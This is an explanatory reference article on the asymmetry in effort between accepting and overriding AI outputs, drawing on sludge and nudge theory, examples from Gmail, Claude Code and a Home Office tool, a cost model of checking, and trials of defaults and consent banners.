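# Friction asymmetry between accepting and overriding AI outputs

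## Sludge, defaults and the effort of disagreeing with an AI

Friction asymmetry, in the use of AI, is the difference between how hard it is for a person to accept an AI output and how hard it is to override it by rejecting, replacing or substantially editing it. Friction is the time, effort, attention or embarrassment that an action involves. The output may be a draft, a recommendation, a request to run a command or a plan for a whole piece of work. Accepting it often takes a single click, while overriding it usually requires the person to read it, work out what is wrong and come up with something better. Many organisations rely on a person's approval as a check on AI, but approval is weak evidence of agreement if disagreeing is much harder.

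Gmail, Google's email service, offers a small example. Suppose a colleague asks for a call on Thursday, Gmail suggests a reply that agrees, and the user would rather talk on Monday. On an Android phone, going by Google's instructions for its Suggested Replies feature, sending the reply as it stands takes three steps:

1. Open the email.
2. Tap the suggested reply.
3. Tap Send.

Changing what the reply commits the user to takes more:

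1. Open the email and tap the suggested reply.
2. Read the draft against the colleague's message and notice that it agrees to Thursday.
3. Delete that sentence and write another that declines and proposes Monday.
4. Check that the rest of the draft still fits.
5. Tap Send.

On a computer, the user can ask the software to rewrite the draft. According to Google, the user of Gmail's "Help me write" tool types a new instruction into a prompt bar and gets a new draft, which the user then has to read. Buttons labelled Formalize, Friendly and Shorten adjust tone and length with one click, but a user who changes their mind about Thursday still has to type the change. Both features can also pull details such as flight times and booking codes from the user's other emails, and a user who doubts one of these details has to open a list of sources and compare.

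### Nudge, default and sludge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea of the nudge in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They argued that governments and firms could help people choose better by redesigning the setting in which they choose, the "choice architecture", without taking any option away. A nudge is a feature of that setting that steers people in this way. *Nudge, not sludge* (Thaler, 2018) gives the example of a navigation app, which offers routes but leaves the driver free to take a detour. The app is software that makes a recommendation, and the driver can override it just by turning the wheel.

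A default, probably the best-known kind of nudge, is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) explains that keeping the preselected option takes no deliberation, and people tend to prefer an existing state to the work of weighing alternatives. Defaults can also spare people paperwork. In *Sludge and Ordeals*, Sunstein (2018) described an American programme that enrols eligible children for free school meals without an application from their parents. It reached more than 11 million children in the 2014–15 school year, about 91 percent of those eligible.

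A suggested email reply is close enough to a default to be called one, because the user only has to confirm what the software has prepared. It is not a default in the strict sense, since nothing is sent until the user taps Send.

Sludge is the unwelcome counterpart of the nudge. A stock example, which UChicago News takes from Thaler and Sunstein, is a newspaper that lets people subscribe with one click but cancel only by telephone, during limited hours. Researchers agree that this is sludge but disagree on how to define the term.

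Thaler first described sludge as "nudging for evil", and told the news site Quartz that its two defining characteristics were "friction and bad intentions". Bad intentions are hard to establish, because outsiders rarely know what a designer intended. Requiring them may also exclude many cases where the friction is unintended. Shahab and Lades (2021), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, point out that paperwork requirements can pile up over the years without anyone planning it, and that experts may not notice difficulties that trouble everyone else. A software team could easily build a one-key approval without ever considering what refusing would involve.

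Sunstein's definition of sludge does not require bad intentions. In 2018 he applied the word to friction of any size that people meet when they want to go in one direction or another, and he allowed that some of it does good. It can keep ineligible people out of a benefit programme, slow down an impulsive decision, protect privacy, or ration a scarce good to those who need it most. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020), which urged institutions to regularly review the burdens they impose, narrowed the word to "excessive or unjustified frictions". The two definitions are in tension. As Shahab and Lades observe, if sludge is excessive by definition, then the right amount of it is zero, yet Sunstein has also co-written a paper on "optimal sludge".

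A third view, from Stuart Mills in 2020, is that a nudge towards one option is also sludge against the others, because making one option easier makes the rest harder by comparison. A supermarket display that brings healthy food forward is a nudge towards the salad and sludge against the crisps. Sunstein had made much the same remark about healthy food in a footnote two years earlier. Since sludge in this sense can be good or bad, Mills calls a nudge or sludge "Pareto" if it leaves the person better off and "rent-seeking" if it leaves the person worse off.

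Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, compared these definitions on whether sludge has to consist of friction and whether it has to be harmful. He prefers to define sludge as the mirror image of the nudge, covering any technique that leaves people worse off "as judged by themselves". One of his examples is online betting sites, which let customers cap their own deposits but offer menus that suggest caps as high as £100,000 a month. When the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that the British government set up to apply this research, replaced the menu with a blank box, the average cap fell by 40 percent. The high suggestions had raised people's choices by serving as a reference point, not by adding friction, since typing a number is, if anything, more work than picking one from a menu.

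That result is also relevant to AI. A draft can influence what a person writes simply because they see it first, and making the draft easier to edit would not remove that influence. The narrower definition of sludge is more useful for studying effort. It defines sludge as excessive or unjustified friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want. This definition doesn't require proof of motive, and it separates the effect of effort from that of suggestion.

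### Action, judgement and consequence

Overriding an AI is more of a burden than accepting its output, for three reasons. First, changing the output may take many clicks when accepting it takes one. Second, a person can accept without reading, but needs to know what is wrong before changing anything and may have to give a reason. Third, a refusal can stop the work or require an explanation to somebody else. Shahab and Lades sort the burdens of sludge along similar lines, into finding information, evaluating options, carrying out a decision, and the stress or stigma that goes with it.

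In the email example, nearly all the friction of overriding the AI comes from judgement and action. The user has to spot the wrong day and type a new sentence. Rejecting the draft has only mild consequences, since the colleague waits a little longer for an answer and nobody asks the user to explain the decision. Google invites feedback on bad drafts but does not require it.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends enforcement steps for officials to consider in migrants' cases. It uses fixed rules and no machine learning, but officials face the same choice between accepting and rejecting its recommendations as they would with an AI system. The campaign group Privacy International (2025) obtained the training materials through freedom of information requests and described them in a complaint to the data protection regulator. Caseworkers accept a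 recommendation without giving an explanation, but to reject one in the part of the tool that deals with removals from the country, they have to choose a reason from a drop-down menu and then update other Home Office systems so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. They have 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection, so acceptances become final sooner.

The Home Office disputes this account. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the same regulator on one of those information requests, the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for either answer. It also says that accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger any action, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework systems. If that is right, both answers involve some data entry, and the difference in effort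 is smaller than the complaint implies. The demand for a reason and the unequal time limits remain. Privacy International asked in *Automating the hostile environment* what would stop officials with heavy caseloads from rubber-stamping recommendations. The question is fair, but it is based on the tool's design rather than a count of what officials did with it.

Users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, often have to accept or refuse an action before it happens. The agent requests approval for each such action through a permission prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Approving and refusing take about the same physical effort. But to refuse sensibly, the user has to understand the command, which may be a dense line of code, and refusing leaves the task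 unfinished until the user or the agent finds another way. Some prompts also offer the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which Anthropic says approves the command and moves the session to a mode without routine prompts. A user who wants a standing refusal has to set up a permission rule separately.

Most new users will not see these prompts very often. By November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code started in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place unless the user switches to Manual.

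A plan approval covers more, because the agent asks the user to approve a whole course of action before it starts. Claude Code's plan mode ends with such a request and gives the user three answers. Two approve the plan, either in auto mode or with a review of each edit. The third, "No, keep planning", lets the user tell the agent what to change. The user can also press Ctrl+G to open the plan in a text editor and rewrite parts of it. All three sources of asymmetry are present: approving takes one keystroke, a useful refusal takes a written objection, and in most sessions no edits happen until the user approves. Shift+Tab normally switches to the next mode, but while the approval request is on screen it approves the plan, so a user trying to leave plan mode can approve the plan by accident. Anthropic tells users to press Esc first.

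A prompt can therefore favour Yes even when its Yes and No buttons are the same size and sit side by side. Equal buttons only equalise the effort of pressing them. A person can press either one without thinking, but Yes lets the work go on, while No leaves them with a stalled task and no idea what to ask for next. The wording of the question may matter too. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) cites a long line of behavioural research in which people choose differently depending on whether they are asked what they accept or what they reject, even when the options are the same. The effect persists when everyone has to answer and neither answer takes more effort.

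### When the gap is sludge

Much of the gap in effort between accepting and overriding an AI's suggestion comes from the work the tool saves people who accept. Before Gmail suggested replies, declining a call meant typing a couple of sentences. It still does, but agreeing now takes a single click. On Mills's account, the typing is therefore sludge, at least relative to the click. This is consistent as a description but no basis for a complaint, because every labour-saving tool would then produce sludge in proportion to the labour it saved. Thaler's account is too narrow, because it excludes any burden that nobody intended. Sunstein's later wording seems the most promising, but it doesn't specify what "excessive" means when the comparison is with a single click.

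The time and effort of overriding an AI output are better compared with those of doing the job without the AI. If they are about the same, accepting is easier only because the AI saves the user work. If overriding takes more, because of a form, a delay or a lost piece of work, the excess needs a justification. It may serve the user or another purpose that can justify it, such as protecting other people from a hasty decision. If it serves no such purpose and the designer could remove it without losing anything of value, it is sludge, whatever the designer intended. This test borrows from Shahab and Lades, who define the relevant costs as those a person must bear to make an action happen but which may create no value for that person.

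The effort of rewriting an email is easy to justify. So is the effort of typing an objection when refusing a plan, because the agent would otherwise have little to go on for the next version.

Other cases look worse. *Imposing AI*, a 2025 paper on design patterns that push AI features on users, reports that the note-taking program Notion adds an "AI Summary" field to every new database, and that users can delete every other field through the menu but can only "ignore" this one. The case concerns an AI feature, not an output, but it is a very clear instance of sludge because the delete command already exists for the other fields.

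Microsoft Outlook is a less clear-cut case. Its Copilot assistant can write several versions of an email, but users can't edit any of them by hand until they choose one to keep. According to Microsoft, keeping one closes the assistant and deletes the rest. Users who send a draft unchanged also have to keep it first, so everyone makes the extra click. But deleting the other versions mainly affects users who wanted to combine two of them, and it is hard to see how they benefit.

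IPIC's requirement to give a reason for a rejection shows why the test has to compare the two paths as well as assess the burden on one of them. The training materials say that the reasons help to identify faults in the rules and the data, and abolishing the menu would lose that benefit. But reasons given only for rejections reveal only the faults that a caseworker noticed. A short explanation for a sample of acceptances would reveal some of the faults they missed, and would also narrow the gap between the two paths. The difference between 5 and 20 days has no such evident use.

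The test has three weaknesses. Shahab and Lades stress that the same form weighs more on a person who is already worried or short of time. Two users of one interface may therefore disagree in good faith about whether it contains sludge. Even when the gap in effort consists entirely of saved labour, it can lead people to send replies they would have changed if both options had taken equal effort. This is overreliance, the acceptance of wrong outputs, and removing sludge will not fix it. The baseline can also shift. If a manager sets a caseworker's daily quota on the assumption that most recommendations need one click, the caseworker no longer has the time that unaided work used to take, and so cannot fit in an override even if it takes no more effort than before.

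## A cost model of accepting, checking and overriding

A caseworker with a quota has to decide whether to check a recommendation before deciding whether to override it. People who never check recommendations will hardly ever override them, however easy the software makes overriding. Whether checking is worth the effort depends on a few costs and probabilities, which a simple model combines. The model is original to this reference and has not been fitted to data, and the numbers in the example are illustrative.

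It has six quantities, with all the costs in the same unit, such as seconds:

- *p* is the chance that the output is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that a check catches the error, if there is one.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- *a* is the acceptance cost, the effort of the accepting action alone.
- *v* is the checking cost, the effort of finding out whether the output is right.
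- *r* is the override cost, the effort of replacing an output once the person finds it wanting, including any justification or delay.

Suppose that people never override a correct output by mistake, and that an override always puts things right. Someone who accepts without checking pays the acceptance cost every time and suffers the loss whenever the output is wrong. The average cost per output is

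*a* + *pL*

Someone who checks pays *v* every time. With probability *pd* the check catches an error, and the person pays *r* to replace the output. Otherwise they accept it and pay *a*. With probability *p*(1 − *d*) the output contains an error that the check missed, and they suffer the loss after all. The average cost is

*v* + *pdr* + (1 − *pd*)*a* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Checking pays when this is less than the cost of accepting blindly, which simplifies to

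*pd*(*L* + *a* − *r*) > *v*

The left-hand side is the average value of a check. A check changes the outcome only when it catches an error, in which case the person avoids the loss and the click to accept but has to do the work of overriding. The right-hand side is the effort of checking, which is required whether or not anything is wrong.

The costs of checking and overriding both make it harder to disagree with an AI, but the checking cost counts in full on every output, while the override cost counts only in the small share of cases where a check finds a problem. If *r* is greater than *L* + *a*, the left-hand side is negative, and a person who cared only about these costs would accept an output they knew to be wrong.

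*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. Its "verification surplus" has almost the same form as the inequality, but it leaves out the acceptance cost and includes the chance that the worker's own replacement is also wrong, which makes checking less worthwhile.

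### A worked example

Suppose an office worker approves AI-drafted replies to customers. Accepting a draft takes 1 second, checking it takes 20 seconds, and rewriting a bad one takes 300 seconds. If a wrong reply goes out, apologizing and fixing the problem takes 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. Checking catches four out of five errors.

If 5 percent of the drafts are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × (1,800 + 1 − 300) seconds, or about 60, and takes 20, so checking is worthwhile. Ten of every 1,000 replies still go out wrong, because checks miss one error in five. The table shows what happens when one or two of the numbers change.

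| Case | Value of a check (seconds) | Cost of a check (seconds) | Does checking pay? | Uncaught errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of drafts wrong | 60 | 20 | Yes | 10 |
| 5% wrong, overriding takes 1,400 seconds | 16 | 20 | No | 50 |
| 5% wrong, worker bears a quarter of the loss | 6 | 20 | No | 50 |
| 1.5% wrong | 18 | 20 | No | 15 |
| 1.5% wrong, 20-second delay on accepting | 18.25 | 20 | No | 15 |
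| 1.5% wrong, checking takes half as long | 18 | 10 | Yes | 3 |

An override could take 1,400 seconds if the employer required a written reason and a supervisor's signature for every rewritten draft. The rule would apply only to drafts the worker had found to be wrong, but it would remove the reason to look for errors. Only a large increase in override time would do this, because at a 5 percent error rate only one check in 25 ends in an override. Adding one second to each check therefore discourages checking as much as adding 25 seconds to each override.

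### Better AI and uncaught errors

A more accurate AI can also lead people to stop checking. When the share of wrong drafts falls from 5 percent to 1.5 percent, a check costs slightly more than it is worth, and 15 errors per 1,000 drafts get through instead of 10. With these numbers, checking is worth its cost only when the error rate is above about 1.7 percent. As the rate drops below that point and people stop checking, the number of errors that get through jumps from about 3 per 1,000 to about 17. Without checks, the error rate has to fall to 1 percent before customers receive as few errors as they did when it was 5 percent and people checked.

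The better AI is still an improvement overall. The average time per draft, including losses from errors, is 51 seconds when 5 percent of drafts are wrong and the worker checks them, and 28 seconds when 1.5 percent are wrong and the worker doesn't check. The worker is right to stop checking, provided that *L* includes all the losses an error causes.

The sudden jump in errors comes from treating a check as all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) lets the worker choose how long to check, with each extra minute less likely to turn up an error than the one before. Workers who know the AI's true error rate then check for a little less time as it improves, and the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same. In Lijo's example, where the loss from a missed error is ten hours, that share is about 0.85 percent. Once the AI's own error rate drops below this figure, checking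 stops, and further improvements in the AI reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error.

Some checks, such as reading a long contract, can be done more or less thoroughly, while others, such as opening a source to look up one figure, are nearly all-or-nothing. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked the figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. The reviewer tended to check everything or nothing, and it switched between the two close to the break-even point implied by the costs in its instructions.

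In the same experiment, Lijo led the reviewer to underestimate *p* by telling it that the drafts contained errors one-tenth as often as they really did. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. In the office example, a worker who believes that 1 percent of drafts are wrong when 5 percent are will stop checking and let through 50 errors per 1,000 drafts. It also takes many checks to show that an AI is accurate enough to leave unchecked. By the statistical rule Lijo uses, the worker would need to check about 180 drafts in a row thoroughly and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1.7 percent.

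There is some evidence that people put in less effort when the AI is more accurate. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications and told them how accurate their AI assistant was. Recruiters whose AI was right 85 percent of the time spent less time on each application and made less accurate assessments than those whose AI was right 75 percent of the time. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, but weaker on a count of correct decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without an AI.

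Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar drop in effort but a different effect on accuracy. Participants took 47 seconds on average to judge whether a statement was true, and they spent about 40 percent less time when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave even odds. The lost effort was too small to cancel the benefit of the AI's information. Participants relied too much on their own judgement and would have done better to follow the AI whenever it gave a confident assessment. A drop in checking is therefore a poor measure of harm unless one also knows how good the checks were.

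### Who bears the loss

The calculation changes if other people bear some of the loss from errors. Suppose customers and colleagues bear three quarters of it. The worker then loses 450 seconds to an uncaught error instead of 1,800, and a check is worth only 6 seconds to the worker even when 5 percent of drafts are wrong. Not checking saves the worker about 14 seconds per draft but loses everyone else about 54.

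Huang and colleagues model this conflict by giving the worker and the employer separate stakes in the outcome. In their main illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. They show that a more capable AI can make workers who are bad at spotting its errors less valuable to the employer, because these workers now delegate tasks they used to do better by hand. A small change in skill can move a worker straight from doing the job by hand to accepting the AI's version unchecked. None of this requires the worker to be biased or misinformed. One remedy they consider is to reward checking directly, which works only if the employer can observe it.

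### Evidence that people weigh these costs

The model assumes that people respond, at least roughly, to costs and losses. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued for this view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They described overreliance as a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one, in which people weigh the costs and benefits of doing a task themselves or verifying the AI's answer against those of simply relying on the AI. Other researchers had attributed overreliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

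Five experiments tested this with 731 online participants, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. When participants saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, where it saved the most work, but not in the easy or medium ones. Spelling out the route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

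In a small exploratory test, the display made the AI's mistakes obvious by turning the route blue after the point where it went through a wall. The 15 participants who saw this version accepted no wrong answers.

These results support two parts of the inequality: the highlighted route made checking easier, and the bonus made errors more costly. They provide much less evidence about the override cost. Choosing a different exit took one click, the same as accepting the AI's. Participants still had to find the right exit, but a bigger maze made both finding it and checking the AI's answer harder. The framework of Vasconcelos and colleagues has no separate term for overriding, and it allows for benefits, such as enjoyment, that the inequality omits. The mazes were also a low-stakes task with one right answer, and the explanations always showed the AI's route accurately, whereas a draft email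 comes with no guarantee of an accurate explanation.

### Why delay alone does little

One common proposal is to slow people down before they accept. In the office example, with 1.5 percent of drafts wrong, a 20-second wait raises the time needed to accept a draft from 1 second to 21. The value of a check rises by only a quarter of a second and is still less than the time the check takes. The effect is small because people who check must also wait, except in the roughly one case in 83 where they catch an error and override the draft.

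A delay would have to last nearly three minutes to make checking worthwhile here. Over 1,000 drafts, that adds more than 45 hours of waiting to prevent 12 errors that would have taken up 6 hours in all. Halving the time a check takes would be enough to make checking worthwhile again, and would leave 3 errors per 1,000 drafts. The software could perhaps do this by showing each promise in the draft next to the customer's request. Halving the time an override takes, to 150 seconds, isn't quite enough, because it raises the value of a check to only 19.8 seconds, still slightly less than the time a check takes.

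The argument holds only if the wait and the check don't overlap. If the Accept button stays grey for 20 seconds while the draft is on the screen, the worker can read the draft in that time, and checking takes no extra time. If the worker works on another task during the wait, checking still takes time away from other tasks.

The same reasoning applies to cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that such steps reduce overreliance by making reliance on the AI take more effort. In the model, adding effort to acceptance has little effect by itself. A forcing step should do more if it gets people to do part of the check. For instance, if it asks for their own answer first, they then only have to compare it with the AI's.

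### Other reasons for keeping a default

Effort is only one reason people may keep what the software has prepared. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) compared three explanations for why people stay with defaults. People may want to avoid the physical effort of responding and the mental effort of deciding what they want. They may take the default as advice from whoever set it, which researchers call implied endorsement. Or they may treat the default as a reference point, something they already have, so that changing it feels like a loss.

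All three can operate at once when someone accepts an AI draft, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if accepting and overriding took the same number of clicks.

If people accept AI outputs because overriding takes more clicks, equalising the clicks should reduce acceptance to the level that their own preferences would produce. It should change little if they accept to avoid the effort of thinking, because they can still accept without reading. Many theories of defaults appeal to the time and trouble of deciding, but *The Limits of Defaults (2021)* notes that surprisingly little research had properly examined decision time.

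If people accept a draft because they read it as advice, making accepting and overriding take the same number of clicks should not change how often they accept. They should accept less often when they learn that the draft is not a recommendation or that its source is unreliable. People may read advice into a default set by a government or a shop when none was intended. An AI system's output often is a recommendation, and following it is sensible if the system is usually right. In the model, endorsement lowers people's estimate of the error rate.

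If the draft acts as a reference point, making accepting and overriding take the same number of clicks should again make no difference. Getting people to think of the alternative before they look for reasons to keep the draft should help. In the model, the sense of loss from giving up the draft would add to the override cost, but timing people would not measure it.

Dinner and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by asking people to imagine that a contractor had fitted their home with one of two kinds of light bulb and offered to swap them without charging for labour. Participants were about twice as likely to choose the old-fashioned bulbs if those were already installed. In the first experiment, the reasons people listed and the order in which they listed them predicted who kept the default, but believing that the contractor favoured a bulb or feeling that it was the easier choice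 did not. When the researchers asked people to start with reasons for choosing the other bulb, the default effect disappeared.

This favours the reference-point explanation, but effort had little chance to matter in this experiment. Keeping or swapping the bulbs took only an answer to the contractor, so the experiment comes close to testing defaults when both options take the same number of clicks, and the default effect still appeared. However, the choice was imaginary, and Dinner and colleagues expect each of the three causes to matter in some settings. They add that the remedy depends on the cause. Making it easier to switch addresses effort, while stating clearly whether the default is a recommendation addresses endorsement. If the default shapes what people want, the designer has to work out which option will serve them best.

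### What the model leaves out

The model treats every output as if it were the person's first. In practice, people's attention to a prompt fades as they see it repeatedly, an effect known as habituation. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong and the office worker keeps checking but catches only two errors in five instead of four, 30 errors per 1,000 drafts get through instead of 10. Checking is still worthwhile under the model, and someone counting checks would not notice the decline.

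Pride in their work can lead some people to check a draft carefully even when checking takes more time than it saves, because they don't want to put their name to a mistake. It can lead others to rewrite a good draft because they want it to sound like them. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that trust and intrinsic rewards affect reliance, but did not study them.

Checking also teaches people how reliable the AI is, a benefit the inequality leaves out. *When Should Users Check? (2025)* models when people should stop to check an AI agent during a task with many steps. The model counts only time, but the paper suggests that as agents make fewer errors, the main value of checking shifts from catching errors to keeping people's trust in line with the agent's performance. An occasional check may then be worthwhile even when the benefit for that one output doesn't justify the effort. Practice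 may also make people faster at checking and rewriting, and people who never override lose that practice.

Finally, the model assumes that people never override a correct output by mistake. Suppose the office worker needlessly rewrites one in 20 correct drafts. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong, this adds an average of about 14 seconds per draft, and checking is still worthwhile. But if each needless rewrite also introduces an error, the average increase is about 100 seconds, and the worker would do better to accept every draft unread.

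Mistaken overrides are also hard to tell apart from missed errors. Huang and colleagues applied their model to one clinician's readings of 38 patient cases, counting a reading as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The AI alone was right in 36.8 percent of cases, the clinician with the AI in 39.5 percent and the clinician alone in 44.7 percent. The researchers inferred that the clinician caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. But their model, too, assumes that mistaken overrides never happen, so the clinician may have caught more errors than that and also changed some of the AI's correct readings to wrong ones.

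## Randomised trials of defaults, consent banners and hospital alerts

Long before people were approving AI drafts, researchers were testing how choices change when one option becomes easier or harder to choose but the list of options stays the same. Their experiments dealt with savings accounts, website tracking and prescriptions. Participants could nearly always choose differently, usually with a phone call or a few clicks. In the better experiments, researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences in behaviour came from the design rather than from who used it.

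### The average effect of a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. In each comparison, some people had to opt in to an option and others had to opt out of it. The opt-out groups ended up with the option more often, by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, the gap averaged 27 percentage points.

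That is the gap between two opposite defaults, and the gap between a default and no default would normally be smaller. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an organ donation experiment that included all three conditions. When donating was the default, 82 percent of participants chose to donate, compared with 42 percent when not donating was the default and 79 percent when they had to choose without a default. Nearly the whole gap therefore came from the default against donating. The natural comparison for an AI draft is with no draft. Jachimowicz and colleagues did not study that comparison, because they excluded experiments that compared a default only with a forced choice.

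The effects also varied widely around the average. Defaults had a statistically significant positive effect in 46 of the 58 comparisons, no significant effect in ten and a significant negative effect in two. Only about 2 percent of the variation looked like sampling error. Effects were larger for consumer purchases, perhaps because people care less about which product they buy, and seemed smaller for environmental choices. Checks for missing studies gave no sign that selective publication had inflated the average, though Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

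To find out why defaults work, two trained coders rated the likely role of effort, implied endorsement and a sense of already having the default in each study. Effects were about a third of a standard deviation larger for each additional point on the endorsement scale, and larger by about the same amount when the default looked like the existing state of affairs. Studies in which switching took more effort did not show larger effects (−0.05 standard deviations per point, with a standard error of 0.15).

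This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter. The coders had to judge effort from descriptions of the studies, and they agreed only moderately. More importantly, effort hardly varied in the original studies, whereas governments and firms vary it a good deal. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement. The meta-analysis contains little variation of that kind, so it can't show how such a requirement affects the opt-out rate.

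Time pressure may also matter. In the four experiments of *The Limits of Defaults*, one of them with a nationally representative sample, defaults had a bigger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. Caseworkers with daily quotas have to decide quickly, as does anyone with a long queue of AI drafts to approve.

### A savings account in Afghanistan

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, ran a field experiment to separate the possible causes of default effects. They worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, on a new savings account for its staff, funded by payroll deductions. They randomly assigned each of 949 employees a starting contribution of 0 or 5 percent of salary and an employer match of 0, 25 or 50 percent of the amount the employee saved. Employees could switch to any rate from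 0 to 10 percent by telling the human resources department in person or by phone, email or text message.

After two months, 68 percent of those who started at 5 percent were saving, compared with 28 percent of those who started at 0. This 40-point difference was about as large as the effect of the 50 percent top-up. Among employees who received no top-up, the figures were 48 percent and 1 percent. Even with the most generous top-up, about four in ten of those who started at 0 stayed there and received no extra money.

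The design largely rules out endorsement as an explanation. Roshan told employees that a lottery had set their starting rate, so they had little reason to read it as advice. If they had taken 5 percent as a recommendation, more of those who started at 0 should have chosen that rate, but only six did. Most people who opted in chose the maximum of 10 percent.

Blumenstock and colleagues also think the effort of switching is an unlikely cause, since employees could switch by text message. In a survey during the trial, 87 percent of employees said they fully understood how the account worked. But only somewhat more than 70 percent knew they could change their rate by calling human resources, which weakens the case a little. For some of the others, having to find out how to switch may have been part of the obstacle.

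By the end of the second month, almost nobody was still switching. The researchers then tried several ways to get people to reconsider their rate and counted how many changed it the same day or the next.

| What employees received | Number of employees | Changed their rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phone survey about their finances | 441 | 3 (0.7%) |
| Text message stating their rate and the number to call | 224 | 6 (2.7%) |
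| Offer of a consultation by phone | 469 | 54 (11.5%) |

In the consultation, a human resources staff member offered to calculate how much the employee would save at different rates, and could change the rate during the call. Of the 295 employees who completed a consultation, 95 asked for the calculation, and about half of these switched. Of the 200 who didn't ask, seven switched. Employees who already wanted to switch may have been more likely to ask, so the calculation may not account for the whole difference. The call also meant that employees didn't have to contact anyone, but the text message, which left them only a number to dial, had almost no effect.

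The main obstacle therefore seems to have been deciding on a rate. In the cost model, this resembles the checking cost more than the override cost, and the experiment supports the prediction that making judgement easier does more than making the final action easier. But the benefit may be small, since even a personal phone call from human resources changed the rate of only about one employee in nine.

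Procrastination made employees less likely to change their starting rate. Blumenstock and colleagues measured present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. Employees near the top of the range for this bias were about 9 percentage points more likely to stay at their starting rate than those near the bottom. Someone who approves AI drafts faces a similar trade-off, because checking takes effort now and the loss from an error comes later. In the cost model, present bias would reduce the weight given to *L*.

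After the six months, the employer ended the top-ups and asked every employee to choose whether to keep saving, with no default. Among employees who had never had a top-up, the gap between the two starting-rate groups fell from 47 percentage points to 16. Some of the remaining gap may reflect experience, since people who had saved by default had become more likely to say they tried to save each month. Blumenstock and colleagues could not rule out every explanation based on reference points, and their participants were salaried staff who earned far more than most Afghans. The experiment also tested a default in the strict sense, which an AI draft is not.

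### One more click on a consent banner

A cookie consent banner is closer to the buttons under an AI output, because it often interrupts people in the middle of another task to get their agreement. European law requires websites to obtain freely given consent before they track visitors for advertising.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, measured what happens when refusing takes longer than accepting. Their browser extension showed consent notices to 40 people in the United States during their normal browsing. Each person saw each of eight designs four times, for a total of 1,280 answers. Some designs had "accept all" and "reject all" buttons on the first page. Others had only "accept all" there, and anyone who wanted to refuse had to open a second page.

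Removing the reject button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 percentage points when the notice blocked the website (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 29) and by 23 points when it was a banner that left the website usable. Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular sites in Britain and found that only 12.6 percent let visitors reject everything in as few clicks as it took to accept. Google was later fined €150 million for requiring an extra click to refuse, according to *Cookiescanner* (2023).

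The 22-point difference can't be attributed to the extra click alone, because the option to refuse was also out of sight on a second page. In 93 percent of cases participants never went beyond the first page, and some said afterwards that the notice had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on the second. People who didn't know they could refuse weren't deciding whether it was worth another click. The experiment measures the combined effect of the extra click and the hidden option, which is also what a software company would produce by moving an "edit" or "reject" button into a menu.

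The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and the researchers recruited them largely through a computer science mailing list. They may have been better than most people at finding a hidden option. The researchers also dropped eight people who said that being in the study had affected their answers.

For some participants, the friction seems to have been sludge. When Nouwens and colleagues showed people a chart of their own answers, 11 disagreed at least somewhat that these matched their ideal settings. People most often attributed a mismatch to the design of the notices, including how often they appeared and how they got in the way. One participant rejected everything, however many clicks it took.

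*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) used a much larger sample, 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. In the most relevant of its three experiments, more than 36,000 visitors each saw one of nine notices. One version listed four optional categories of cookie, such as analytics and marketing, with every box already ticked, and another showed the same list with the boxes empty. Visitors could close either notice with one click on Submit. Without changing any boxes, they accepted all four categories in the first version and none in the second.

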